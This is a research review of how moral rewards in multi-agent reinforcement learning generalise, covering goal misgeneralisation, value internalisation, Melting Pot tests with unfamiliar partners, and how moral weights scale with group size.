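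Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and fell further as that share increased. Shah and colleagues confined the training coins to the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent still learned to collect coins anywhere. Even within that range, the coin was probably short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels, because the researchers chose positions at intervals of 10% of the level's length.

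The same remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, but the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

In another maze, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. In training, the agent would have earned the same reward by pursuing either the colour or the shape. A moral reward can be ambiguous in the same way. If every needy agent in training is small and green, an agent may learn to help small green agents whether or not they need it.

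Shah and colleagues' gridworld examples are closer to the situations that moral rewards are meant for. In one, an agent earns points for apples, loses them when monsters catch it, and can collect shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to collect shields, because monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem. The rules were the same throughout, but the agent had created an unfamiliar situation by destroying the monsters. An agent that learns to feed hungry neighbours could likewise create one by feeding them until nobody is hungry.

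In the other example, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. Early in training, the agent is so unskilled that chopping faster always increases its reward. It learned to chop faster and usually cut down every tree. It learned to leave some standing only after a long period of almost no reward. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered. So an agent that learns during deployment can do permanent damage before the reward changes its behaviour.

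None of this shows how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation.

### How often training must separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how many revealing cases an agent has to see. They call a training level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one. In the apple world, a board with the weak agent away from the corner is distinguishing.

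Suppose a share α of the levels are distinguishing levels, the return on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. An agent with the wrong goal loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, this agent meets the stopping condition. For example, if the weak agent leaves the corner on one board in a hundred, the agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the achievable return. The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but doesn't show that this is likely.

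The researchers then trained agents in three maze gridworlds with different values of α. The last column shows roughly how large α had to be for agents to learn the intended goal under ordinary training, which draws levels at random.

| Gridworld | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
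| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. In the apple world, the corner-going agent has no regret when the weak agent is in the corner and high regret when the weak agent is elsewhere, so selecting levels with high regret trains it more often on boards of the second kind. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The most powerful version worked in all three gridworlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

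That version had an unrealistic advantage because an algorithm calculated the best possible return for each maze. When the researchers instead estimated this return from the agent's own past results, the method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests world. The best possible return for a moral term would be even harder to calculate in a world with many agents, because it depends on how everyone else behaves. The theoretical guarantee also covers only the levels that the training program can generate.

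In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent proposes targets for itself and a separate component rejects bad ones. The paper argues that this also reduces goal misgeneralisation. But it concentrates on targets the agent wrongly treats as reachable, so the method may not reject an empty corner, which the agent can reach.

### When the reward stops

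An agent trained on a moral reward may later have to act without that reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated this in *Value Internalization* with a caregiver, a program that rewards the agent for a while and then stops. The agent moved around a 5×5 grid with three obstacles. It lost 0.045 points for each forward step and received 0.4 from the caregiver for reaching a green square, enough to offset eight steps.

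The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and the agent continued to learn. Its performance soon fell to zero, because every step now brought a penalty and no reward. This kind of unlearning is separate from goal misgeneralisation. It occurs only if the agent keeps learning, so a frozen policy would not have changed.

To prevent unlearning, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and action while the caregiver was present. The agent first maximised R0 + Re, where the task reward R0 is the step cost and the caregiver's reward serves as the moral term Re. It later maximised R0 + R̂e, where R̂e is the second network's prediction of Re. With the second network, the agent's performance did not measurably decline after the caregiver left.

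Another experiment tested whether the behaviour would extend to a harder task. The agent trained with one obstacle and then faced five without the caregiver. One version kept its old policy unchanged and had some success. Another continued learning from the predicted reward for 6,000 more episodes and did significantly better. It did not differ significantly from a version that learned from the caregiver's real reward, although ten runs of each may have been too few to detect a modest difference. The predicted reward probably carried over better than the policy because it only has to be accurate for one action at a time, while a policy has to get a whole sequence of actions right.

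A separate experiment tested helping. A boulder blocked another player's path to its goal, and the agent could pick up the boulder and move it. The caregiver rewarded the agent whenever the other player reached the goal. After the caregiver left, the agent with the prediction network kept helping on newly generated boards, while the agent without it stopped. But these boards came from the same generator as the training boards, and each had one player who needed the same kind of help. Only the navigation experiment tested a harder task, so the study doesn't show whether helping would carry over to one.

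The prediction network can also learn the wrong reward. When the network was trained on a twelfth of the usual data, the agent earned more and more predicted reward but reached the green square less often, sometimes going round in loops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a caregiver might naturally reward the agent as it moves the boulder. Without a further ability to interpret the reward, the agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal. An internal reward can preserve good behaviour after training, but the designer still has to make sure that the network has learned the right one.

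### When helping costs more

Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent keeps helping as helping requires more sacrifice. They put a tall agent and a short agent in a world with red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick and eat all the fruit. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and fails 70% of the time when it tries to pick from shrubs. The tall agent can't tell the two colours apart, so it has to learn from the short agent's failed attempts which fruit to pick and drop for it.

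The researchers made helping a greater sacrifice by placing a desert between the red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can't eat while crossing it, so a wider desert means more lost meals. In training, the desert was up to 15 cells wide. The test used widths from 0 to 20, including some in between that the agents had never seen.

The moral term penalised the tall agent for being ahead:

r′ = r − β · max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0)

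Here r is the tall agent's own reward from eating, and r̃ is a running total of each agent's recent rewards. The coefficient β is a moral weight. Mao and colleagues trained one tall agent at each of three values of β. As the desert widened, the agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5. The agent with β = 0.25 stopped helping once it required a greater sacrifice.

This is some evidence of policy transfer, since the agents faced new trade-offs without further training. It is weaker evidence about why they acted as they did. A higher β makes a longer detour worthwhile, so the agents would probably rank in this order even if each simply maximised its reward. The tall agent can also reduce the penalty by eating less, which does not help its partner.

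Mao and colleagues say they can't yet draw any conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, since an agent might keep crossing the desert only because it is inflexible in general. To rule this out, they would have to show that the same agent responds to cost when the behaviour has no moral significance, but they did not run that comparison. They doubt that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent.

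If they are right, the agents have a problem similar to that of the agent with the empty corner. Making it harder to help wouldn't reveal the problem, because an agent that always carries apples to the corner, however long the walk, would look committed to helping as long as the weak agent sat there. A test of what the agent has learned needs to move or remove the weak agent as well as make helping harder.

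### What variety would have to cover

The evidence suggests that training agents in more varied worlds helps, but only if the worlds vary in the right ways. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, and longer episodes stopped agents from hoarding shields. But the agent that ignored the coin had trained on 100,000 levels that differed in everything except the coin's position.

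For a moral term, training would have to break the link between helping and whatever usually accompanies it. In the apple world, that would mean at least the following:

| What training varies | Substitute goal it would expose |
|---|---|
| Where the needy agent is | Take apples to one particular place |
| What it looks like | Feed agents of a certain size or colour |
| Whether anyone is in need | Keep giving in all circumstances |
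| How far away it is | Give only when giving is cheap |
| Whether a supervisor is present | Give only under supervision |

Thinking of everything that matters is harder than covering a long table, since a designer can vary several of its entries at once. Partners need to vary too. Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined scheduling assistant that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings in restaurants, and keeps booking tables when she would now prefer video calls. The omission of pandemics from its training data was unintentional. A designer can list nearly everything that could change in a small gridworld, but the list for a realistic setting has no obvious end.

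Even if the training worlds vary in the right ways, the moral reward has to be correct in all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on distinguishing levels and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. In CoinRun this is easy, because a coin is worth the same wherever it lies. The moral term in the gathering game is less reliable, because it rewards donations whether or not anyone is hungry. An agent will never learn from that term to stop giving when nobody needs it, even if the designer adds more worlds with well-fed neighbours. It could learn this from an outcome-based term that counted survivors, but the designer would have to decide in advance how to treat cases such as a gift that saves one agent and leaves another to starve.

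Another option is to accept that the training reward fits several goals and ask a person to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm used images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information, to produce two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for going right. After a person picked the first, the agent trained on it and collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. This result comes only from the company behind the algorithm. The choice was also unusually easy, because a person could tell the two candidates apart from a pair of pictures. The algorithm also needed images of levels where the coin had moved before it could offer that choice, so a designer who wanted to use it for a moral term would first need some data from the new setting.

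## Unfamiliar partners

Even on the same map, an agent placed with unfamiliar agents instead of its training partners may stop behaving well, or it may keep behaving well to its own detriment. Much of the evidence on this comes from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain introduced in 2021.

### Why agents depend on their training partners

Suppose the strong agent and the weak agent learn together on the apple board. They get used to the weak agent waiting beside the largest tree and the strong agent dropping apples there, so neither has to look for the other. If a stranger who wanders about replaces the weak agent, the strong agent still drops apples by the tree, and the stranger doesn't get them. Training on more boards might not prevent this, because the two agents formed the habit themselves and could form a similar one on any board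 with a tree.

Moral training can add to the problem. When all the agents in a game train on the group's payoff and learn to cooperate, they seldom meet a defector after the early stages. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) argues against purely prosocial training for this reason. Deployed agents will meet uncooperative people and machines, and if they saw only cooperation during training, their designers can't be sure how they will react.

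In the gathering game with the donation box, a weight of 2.6 meant that each donation gave an efficient agent more reward than it took away, whoever took the apple afterwards. All five agents had also learned not to take apples they didn't need. A stranger without that training could keep emptying the box, and nothing in the donors' reward would lead them to stop donating.

In earlier experiments where prosocial training looked promising, the partners were learning too. In *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) put two agents on a 5×5 grid with two plants and a stag. A plant is worth 1 point to the agent that picks it. The stag is worth 5 points to each agent if they reach it together, but an agent that reaches it alone loses points. Selfish learners tend to settle for the safe option in games like this because neither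 can rely on the other to turn up. Making just one agent prosocial could lead both to the better outcome. Presumably the selfish partner had time to learn that the other agent would be there, which a stranger with a fixed policy doesn't have.

### How Melting Pot works

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite, which separates the physical game from the agents in it. The substrate is the game's map, objects and rules. A test scenario adds a background population of previously trained agents that the agents under test have never met.

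A designer first trains a group of agents on the substrate, using any method and as much practice as they like. The policies are then frozen. Some of the trained agents enter the game with the strangers, and the score is the average return of the agents under test. The strangers' returns don't count towards it. There are three kinds of test:

- In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers.
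- In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' way of doing things.
- In universalisation mode, there are no strangers, and copies of a single trained policy fill every place in the game. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The original suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. By default, an agent sees an area of 11×11 cells, mostly in front of it. The researchers created strangers with particular habits by rewarding background agents for specific events, and sometimes combined the resulting behaviours with a short script. One background agent cleans a river only if other players are cleaning it.

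Melting Pot tests whether a policy works with new partners, but not whether it works in a new game. Leibo and colleagues trained a new group of agents for each of the 21 games because observations and available actions may differ between them. A good average score across the suite would show that a training procedure can be rerun successfully in many games, and that the resulting policies can handle unfamiliar partners in the game where they were trained.

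### Selfish and prosocial agents among strangers

Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents with three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. Selfish agents maximised their own return, while prosocial agents maximised the average return of all players. This average is an outcome-based moral reward, and the prosocial agents received no separate task reward. Each agent trained for a billion steps, with one training run per game. The researchers trained no prosocial agents on zero-sum games, where the average return is always zero, so the comparison covers fewer than 21 games.

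To combine results across games with different payoffs, each scenario's scores were rescaled so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. The worst was often an agent that acted at random, and the best was often an "exploiter" that had trained directly on the test scenario.

Overall, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. The clearest failures were in two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky. Prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well as selfish ones with their training partners, but scored closer to random play with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them. They also note that a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

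Clean Up gave the opposite result. Seven players eat apples from an orchard, but the apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Cleaning benefits everyone, but the player who cleans has less time to eat. Only the prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random play, and exploitation is a minor concern if selfish agents never learn to produce anything others could exploit.

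The strangers usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents, except in the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners. Leibo and colleagues measured this only where strangers were the majority, and left out zero-sum games. In Chicken, where the worst outcome is for both players to defect, prosocial agents greatly increased the strangers' average return but made their returns slightly less equal. The researchers suggest this inequality arose because there were not enough prosocial partners for every stranger to find one.

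Part of this pattern changed in the next version of the suite, *Melting Pot 2.0*. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and trained each kind of agent three times. Prosocial agents still did worse overall, but they did best in Stag Hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and two games about harvesting a shared resource, as well as in Clean Up. Stag Hunt had been one of the main examples of exploitation in 2021.

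The two studies differ in their scenarios, training settings and network design, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. The top algorithm also changed, from V-MPO in 2021 to a version of A3C in 2022, probably because the researchers had added a component that rescales rewards. It therefore seems unwise to treat the 2021 scores as evidence about prosocial rewards in general. The finding that has held up best is that neither selfishness nor prosociality works in every game.

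The rescaled scores can also be misleading. In the game Coins, all the trained agents scored well in 2022 because random play did very badly, although none had learned to cooperate.

### Worse by which measure?

Melting Pot's main score counts only the rewards of the agents under test. A different measure can reverse the result, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against a partner who always defects. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The agent might use tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

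| Agent's strategy | Agent's payoff | Defector's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The agent that always cooperates earns the lowest payoff for itself but produces the highest total payoff. If its moral reward is the total payoff, it has made no mistake. Being exploited means it failed to protect itself, which is a moral failure only under a different view of what morality demands.

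The totals in the table depend on how much a victim loses by being exploited, which is one reason to doubt that total welfare is the right moral term. If an exploited cooperator got −3 instead of 0, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the total for unconditional cooperation would fall to 10, while tit-for-tat would produce 19. An agent that maximised the total would then have to stop cooperating with a constant defector. The total-welfare reward supports continued cooperation with an exploiter only when the exploiter gains more than the victim loses, compared with mutual defection.

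A more important reason is that partners respond to how an agent treats them. The background agents in Melting Pot can react during a game, but their policies don't change from one game to the next. Suppose the partner can learn and cares only about its own payoff. Against an unconditional cooperator, its best policy is to defect every time, which gives the pair a total of 40. Against tit-for-tat, its best policy is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, as Baker also notes for games of fixed length. The partner then gets 31 and the agent 27, for a total of 58. So even a designer who cares only about total welfare should want an agent that retaliates, if its partners can learn from it.

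The total also doesn't show who gets what. A designer might reasonably object to 40 points for a defector and none for a cooperator, even though the sum is larger. This objection is weaker if the agent is a machine with no welfare of its own, because its payoff then matters only if it represents something people care about. But a deployed agent usually acts for a user, who bears the loss if it gives way to every aggressive negotiator.

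A norm-based reward can allow for retaliation without a separate calculation of welfare. Tennant and colleagues' deontological agents, trained only on a 5-point penalty for defecting against a recent cooperator, kept cooperating with defectors because nothing in their reward favoured stopping. Adding the game payoff to the reward, with the penalty weighted by w, would change this. In a single round, defecting gains 1 point whatever the partner does, and incurs a penalty of 5w if the partner cooperated last time. For any w above 0.2, the combined reward therefore favours tit-for-tat, at least for an agent that considers only the current round. The agent would cooperate with a partner who has just cooperated and defect against one who has just defected. As is usual with tit-for-tat, one misread move could start a run of retaliation.

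Total welfare therefore seems more useful as one of several measures than as the whole moral reward. Agapiou and colleagues do not make it the main score because it is always zero in zero-sum games. They recommend reporting the strangers' returns, and how equally these are distributed, as secondary measures.

### Training with more varied partners

If agents fail among strangers because they have met only one kind of partner, an obvious remedy is to train them with several. Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did this with training partners that had different social preferences. In the two-player games, one was competitive, one selfish and two prosocial to different degrees. The researchers froze these partners, trained a selfish agent to do as well as possible against them, and then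 tested it with Melting Pot's strangers. The table compares this agent with one trained against selfish partners only, and with the selfish partners themselves.

| Game | Selfish partners themselves | Agent trained against selfish partners | Agent trained against mixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.850 | 0.856 | 0.876 |
| Chicken | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.696 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.754 | 0.777 | 0.738 |
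| Externality Mushrooms | 0.660 | 0.612 | 0.619 |

Mixed partners helped a little in Stag Hunt and did not help in the prisoner's dilemma. The averages cover only three runs, so the small differences may not mean much. The agent's behaviour is more informative than its scores. In Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and usually defect against defectors, while in the prisoner's dilemma it learned to defect against everyone.

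Madhushani and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of variety they had produced among the training partners. Each partner in the prisoner's dilemma either cooperated or defected regardless of what the agent did. Defecting against such partners always earns a higher reward, however many of them cooperate. A selfish agent therefore has no reason to cooperate unless it meets partners who cooperate only when it does.

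Baker's method produces such partners without programming them. At the start of each training game, Baker puts the agents into random groups whose members share rewards in random proportions. Each agent gets a noisy signal of who shares with whom, and some agents' signals are noisier than others'. An agent that can't be sure whether another shares its rewards has to watch how the other behaves. Because the random settings include the ordinary selfish game, Baker could test the agents after training with no shared rewards and no uncertainty.

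In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, selfish training ended in constant defection. Agents trained with Baker's method cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and were certain that they did. This setup is probably the closest to ordinary prosocial training. Baker also found it crucial to include earlier versions of the agents as training partners.

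In a three-player version, agents could watch the others play. An agent that had only watched a stranger until the last round usually treated the stranger as the stranger had treated others. In a harder test, the agent had to tell a former partner from a constant defector after playing with or watching both. It cooperated more with the former partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but was far from perfect at telling them apart. The agents had no moral reward during testing, so behaviour that looked moral continued after the shared rewards that had produced it were removed.

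Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) rely more heavily on past versions in *RPM* (ranked policy memory). During training, they store copies of the agents' policies and sort them into bands by the return the agents were getting at the time. At the start of some games, each agent loads a policy from a randomly chosen band, so agents practise with partners ranging from beginners to experts.

On six Melting Pot scenarios, each from a different game, the method increased returns by about 402% on average compared with MAPPO, the algorithm it builds on. This average is hard to interpret because percentage gains become very large when the starting figure is near zero, and most of the comparison methods did poorly in three of the games. The results for individual games are more modest. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using the ranked memory earned 10.56, while agents that drew stored policies without ranking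 them earned 9.78. In a pure coordination game, the figures were 0.76 and 0.22. A poor choice of band width cut the prisoner's dilemma result to 4.24.

Stored policies vary more reliably in skill than in motives. The Stag Hunt test, for example, put one trained agent among seven unfamiliar agents that all hunted the stag. Success in this test shows that an agent can join cooperators, but does not show that it can protect itself from defectors.

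### What happened when teams competed on the score

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 public contest on four Melting Pot games: the prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up, a planting game and a territory game. 23 teams entered agents in the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios the teams had not had access to. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline on the official score, although the test scenarios turned out to be more similar to the practice ones than the organisers had expected.

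The winning team used no learning. It wrote separate rules for each game and improved them by watching how they performed. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents in the territory game began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. If a neighbour didn't perform the sequence, it was probably a stranger, and the agents tried to attack it while avoiding its fire. Another team planned for its agents to recognise each other in the planting game by turning themselves blue, but it mixed up the codes for red and blue and did badly.

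The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But they ranked each team by its own agents' returns, and many high-scoring teams left the strangers badly off. Trivedi and colleagues describe two agents that worked together to kill the only stranger in the territory game and then divided the land between them. The problem was worst among hand-written policies. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between their own group and strangers, and had not allowed for people writing policies that did.

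The contest agents showed almost the opposite pattern to the prosocial agents of 2021, which often scored worse while the strangers around them did better. A designer who chose between the two groups by Melting Pot's main score would pick the contest agents, which treat outsiders as obstacles. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that scoring agents on several measures of welfare would have discouraged this behaviour, and that ranking teams game by game would have stopped teams from winning through a few strong games.

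### Learning about a partner during the game

More recent work has tried to make agents adapt while they play, so that training need not include every kind of unfamiliar partner. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained selfish agents, with no moral reward, on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent used a network that took the whole history of the game as input. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome, without being told which kind of partner it had.

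The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the random strategies, or told the agents who their partners were, the agents ended up defecting against each other. This held across ten runs. Many of the random strategies respond to the agent's moves, unlike the unconditional partners in Madhushani and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. This may be why varied partners worked here but not in that study.

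Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to mutual extortion. Agents that face random strategies learn to work out how a partner plays and switch to the best reply during the game. Such an agent is open to extortion, because a partner can make cooperating the agent's best reply and then take more than a fair share. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other into cooperating.

An agent like this cooperates because its partner can retaliate. The best reply to a partner who always cooperates is to defect, so the agent would probably exploit an unconditionally prosocial partner. The result weakens the case for using a moral reward to get capable agents of similar strength to cooperate. It is no reason to expect decent treatment of partners who can't retaliate, such as the weak agent on the apple board.

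Other methods try to identify partners more directly. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on the same six Melting Pot games as Qiu and colleagues. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) combines a learned description of the partner with an estimate of what the agent can't see. It reports the highest average performance of the methods compared on partially observable versions of two cooperative games, Overcooked and Burrito, and on one Melting Pot game. How an agent uses better recognition of its partners still depends on its reward. It would help a prosocial agent avoid exploitation, but the winning contest entry used recognition to single out strangers for attack.

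Melting Pot also keeps the physical environment fixed when it changes the partners, whereas a deployed agent is likely to face new partners and a new environment at once. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) moves towards testing this combination with social dilemmas in which the environment also changes.

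## More agents

Each game in Melting Pot has a set number of players, so the suite doesn't test what happens when a group grows. A moral reward that produces good behaviour among four agents can fail among twenty, even if all the agents in the larger group are familiar. In a larger group, an agent may have to sacrifice more to act well, or may earn less moral reward for it, and may find it harder to learn what its own actions achieve.

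### Why the weight depends on the size of the group

A public-goods game isolates the effect of the number of agents. Each of N players has 1 point, and all decide simultaneously whether to keep it or put it into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all N players, including those who put nothing in. With r = 2 and four players, each contributed point returns half a point to every player, so the contributor loses half a point and the other three gain half a point each.

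In general, contributing changes the player's own payoff by r/N − 1 and the sum of the others' payoffs by r(N − 1)/N. If r lies between 1 and N, a selfish player keeps its point, although everyone would be better off if all contributed. Suppose the moral term is the sum of the other players' payoffs, with weight w. Contributing then pays when

w · r(N − 1)/N ≥ 1 − r/N

which gives

w ≥ (N − r) / (r(N − 1))

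With r = 2, the threshold for w is 0.33 with four players and 0.47 with twenty. At w = 0.4, agents trained in the group of four would cooperate fully, but those trained in the group of twenty would learn to keep their points, because each would lose 0.9 points by contributing and gain only 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76.

Here the training method fails to transfer to the larger group. A policy trained in the small group and then frozen would keep contributing in a group of twenty, if it could run there at all, but an agent that kept learning would gradually stop contributing.

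How fast the threshold rises depends on how the designer writes the moral term. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, derive it for a term that adds up everyone's payoffs, including the agent's own. A designer might also use the average of the others' payoffs, which keeps the reward in the same range as the group grows. For r = 2, the thresholds are:

| Moral term | Threshold for w | 4 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents |
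|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the others' payoffs | (N − r) / (r(N − 1)) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Sum of everyone's payoffs | (1 − r/N) / (r − 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Average of the others' payoffs | N/r − 1 | 1 | 9 | 49 |

The two sums describe the same preferences in different units. An agent that puts weight α on everyone's total counts its own payoff 1 + α times and each other agent's payoff α times, which is equivalent to a weight of α/(1 + α) on the others. For twenty agents, α = 0.9 gives 0.9/1.9, the 0.47 in the top row. With either sum, the threshold levels off as the group grows, so a weight of 0.5 on the others' payoffs would be enough in a group of any size. With the average, no fixed weight works for every size, because one contribution moves the average less in a larger group. The prosocial agents in Melting Pot avoided this problem because they had no separate task reward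 for the average to outweigh.

The derivation assumes a single round, a fixed r, and contributions that are worth the same however many others contribute. In repeated play, an agent might contribute for selfish reasons if the others would otherwise stop, so a smaller weight could be enough.

### When numbers make good behaviour easier

The assumption of a fixed r matters most. One contribution then produces 2 points however many agents share them, so the contributor's own share falls from 0.5 points in a group of four to 0.1 points in a group of twenty. Other good deeds spread their benefits differently. Giving away an apple feeds one agent whatever the group's size, while a shouted warning can help everyone who hears it.

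In Apt and Schäfer's version of the prisoner's dilemma for many players, a cooperator pays a cost once and gives the full benefit to every other player. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study a version in which the others share a benefit of fixed size. The weight on the others' payoffs then has to be at least:

| What one good deed does | 4 agents | 20 agents |
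|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 point and produces 2 points, which everyone shares, including the agent | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Costs 1 point and produces 3 points, which the others share | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Costs 1 point and gives 2 points to each of the others | 0.17 | 0.03 |

A larger group doesn't always need a larger moral weight. The designer has to work out who gains from a good deed and how much. Even with the number of agents fixed at five, the weight needed in the gathering game varied with the share of efficient agents.

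In some games, no weight on the group's payoff is large enough to stop agents from taking more than is best for the group. Apt and Schäfer prove this for a shared resource, such as a pasture, where each agent chooses a fraction to use and earns that fraction times the fraction left unused. The group does best when it uses half in total. If one agent then takes slightly more, it gains roughly in proportion to the excess, while the group loses only the square of the excess, so for any weight, a small enough excess is still worth taking.

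The excess can be small, so this result is less discouraging than it looks. When the game is solved with a weight of 1 on everyone's total payoff, two agents reach 98% of the best possible total and twenty agents reach 90%. Without this moral term, two agents reach 89% and twenty reach 18%. The larger group stays further from the best total, but the moral term improves its result much more.

### Finding out what one's own actions achieved

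A large enough weight makes contributing the better choice, but an agent still has to discover this by trial and error. In the public-goods game with r = 2, if each agent's reward is the group's total payoff, every contribution adds exactly 1 to that reward. Early in training, the other agents act more or less at random. If each contributes half the time, their choices give the total a standard deviation of √(N − 1)/2, which is about 0.9 for four agents, 2.2 for twenty and 5 for a hundred. In the larger groups, this variation makes it hard for an agent to detect the effect of its own move.

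An agent can average out the noise by trying each move many times. For the difference between the two moves to be twice its standard error, the agent has to try each move about 2(N − 1) times, or 6 times among four agents and 198 among a hundred. Dividing the total by N doesn't help, since it shrinks the effect and the noise equally. In a gridworld the problem is worse, because an action may affect the others' rewards only hundreds of steps later, and by then the others have changed their behaviour. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

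A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose two strong agents share an apple board with one weak agent, and both receive a moral reward whenever the weak agent eats. If one learns to feed the weak agent before the other does, the other collects the moral reward without helping. When it tries to help, it mostly gets in the way and lowers the reward, so it learns to stand aside, or to gather apples for itself if it has a task reward. The group scores well, but only one of the two strong agents has learned to help. If a designer moves the idle one to another group, the weak agent there may go unfed.

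Difference rewards address both problems by paying each agent only for the difference it made. If G is the group's total and a is the list of everyone's actions, agent i receives

D(i) = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

In the public-goods game, with "keep the point" as the default, the difference reward D(i) is 1 for an agent that contributes and 0 for one that doesn't, whatever the others do. The subtracted part doesn't depend on the agent's own choice, so any move that raises D(i) also raises the total, and replacing the total with D(i) leaves the threshold for w unchanged. Calculating what would have happened otherwise takes one line of arithmetic in a matrix game, but in a gridworld it requires simulating the rest of the episode without the agent's action, including how all the other agents would have reacted.

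Value decomposition avoids the simulation by learning how to split credit among the agents. Each agent's own network estimates a value from what that agent sees and does, and training adjusts all the networks together until their outputs add up to the group's return. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own network. Because the sum takes every agent's actions into account, training no longer treats the other agents' moves as noise. The split is exact in the public-goods game because the total is a sum of individual contributions.

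A plain sum fails when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does, as when two hunters can catch a stag only together. More flexible versions combine the values in other ways, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the group's. All of these versions need a single return for the whole group, so they suit agents trained only on the group's payoff better than agents that also have their own task rewards. They also need one designer who trains all the agents together.

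A norm-based reward avoids the noise problem more simply, because it depends on the agent's own action. An agent that earns a bonus for each donation it makes doesn't have to work out what the other agents contributed to its reward.

Agents can still learn from a group's total reward when the group is of moderate size. The prosocial agents in Melting Pot did best in the seven-player game Clean Up. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, added the total reward to each agent's own in two similar games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Harvest, agents pick apples from a shared orchard that they can exhaust. Weighting the total by 100 noticeably improved welfare in both games, averaged over five runs.

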